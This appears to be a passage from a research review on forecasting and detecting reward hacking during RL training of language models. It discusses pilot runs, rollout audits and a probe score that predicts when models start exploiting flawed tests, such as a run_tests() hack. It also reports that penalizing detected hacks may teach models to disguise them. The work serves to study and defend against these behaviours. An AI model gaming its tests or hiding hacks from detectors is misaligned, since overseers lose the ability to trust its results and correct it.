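Pilots can use far less compute than the main run. The 325 runs by Deng and colleagues took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or 28 per run, while four weeks on 10,500 newer GPUs comes to about 7 million. A pilot can also use a smaller model than the main run, as in the SimHack forecasts. The simulator was also useful for choosing between recipes. Across eight orderings of the same problems, its predicted onset times had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the real ones.

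A pilot takes little compute because it uses few rollouts, which also limits what it can find. A behavior with a rate of 1 in a million has a 5 percent chance of appearing in a pilot of 51,200 rollouts, but would appear about 100 times in a main run of 100 million. Twenty such pilots would raise the chance to 64 percent with about 1 percent of the main run's rollouts. A pilot also need not produce a useful model, so a developer could design it to bring out hacks early, for instance with a higher learning rate, a weaker KL penalty and many problems that the model cannot solve honestly.

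These changes would not reveal a hack that requires skills the model acquires only late in the main run. A small model may also lack skills that the large one has from the start. The forecasts across model sizes worked for a known loophole that both models could exploit, which is easier to forecast than a hack that only the larger model can discover.

### Repeated audits during training

An audit is more likely to find a behavior as the behavior becomes more common. If a cheat starts at a rate of 1 in a million, 10,000 samples from the starting model have a 1 percent chance of including it. Once the rate reaches 1 in 1,000, the same number of samples would contain about ten examples of it. The higher chance of detection helps only if it comes early enough for the developer to act.

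In the 200-step run on LeetCode problems, the run_tests() hack would have appeared about five times in the first 20 steps at its starting rate, long before it became common, so a developer who inspected the rollouts for it would probably have had plenty of warning. Inspecting rollouts also avoids the problem of unrealistic prompts, because the prompts come from the training environments. Reflection AI saved a checkpoint every two steps of its largest run to recover from hardware failures, and a developer could use such checkpoints to return to a point before a hack spread.

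Trends can be informative even when individual estimates are poor. When a fine-tuned copy of the model served as the proposal and wrote the reasoning, the slope of EleutherAI's importance sampling estimates over the first few checkpoints predicted which exploits would emerge. The slope did no better than chance when a prompted Claude model wrote the reasoning instead. The method has not yet been tested in RL.

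Acting on what an audit finds can make later audits less reliable. Deng and colleagues warn that adding a hack detector to the reward may teach the model to disguise its hacks. A developer who penalizes detected hacks therefore needs another way to find them that does not affect the reward.

### Probing for hacks before they become frequent

A model may learn how to exploit its reward before it does so often. Beigi and colleagues tested this by training models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three known loopholes. Their main results come from a Qwen coding model with 14 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the real ones. For each program, they asked whether it solves the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what trick would get it accepted. Two other models graded the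 answers from 0 to 5. The probe score, named PRIME after the paper's title, is the share of programs for which all three answers got at least 4.

The model began to judge correctness well at about step 27, to predict the test results at step 47, and to explain the trick at step 103. The combined score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and the hacking rate reached a sustained 25 percent at about step 164, 40 steps later.

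The score also distinguished between checkpoints with similar hacking rates. The table gives the average hacking rate 20 steps later for 200 checkpoints saved before sustained hacking began.

| Probe score | Now hacking below 5% | Now hacking 5–15% | Now hacking 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high probe score went on to hack more than low-scoring checkpoints that already hacked in 15 to 30 percent of rollouts. Timing may explain some of this difference, because the score rises during training and later checkpoints are closer to the onset of hacking, regardless of what the probe measures. The probe also needs examples of the hacks, so it may miss a loophole that nobody has thought of.

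The score is useful during training, since it was still low when RL began. It is unknown whether differences between starting models would predict anything. A strong model might explain every trick correctly before RL and still not use any of them. Golechha and colleagues used documents to teach GPT-OSS models to describe hacks, but the models did not then learn to use those hacks during RL.

The probe was most useful after the reward changed. At about step 180, when the model was hacking in 40 percent of rollouts, Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but the probe score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. It may have returned faster partly because a hack at 3 percent is already common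 enough to spread quickly. A developer who repairs one checker and then adds new environments with other flaws could see hacking return much faster than it first developed.
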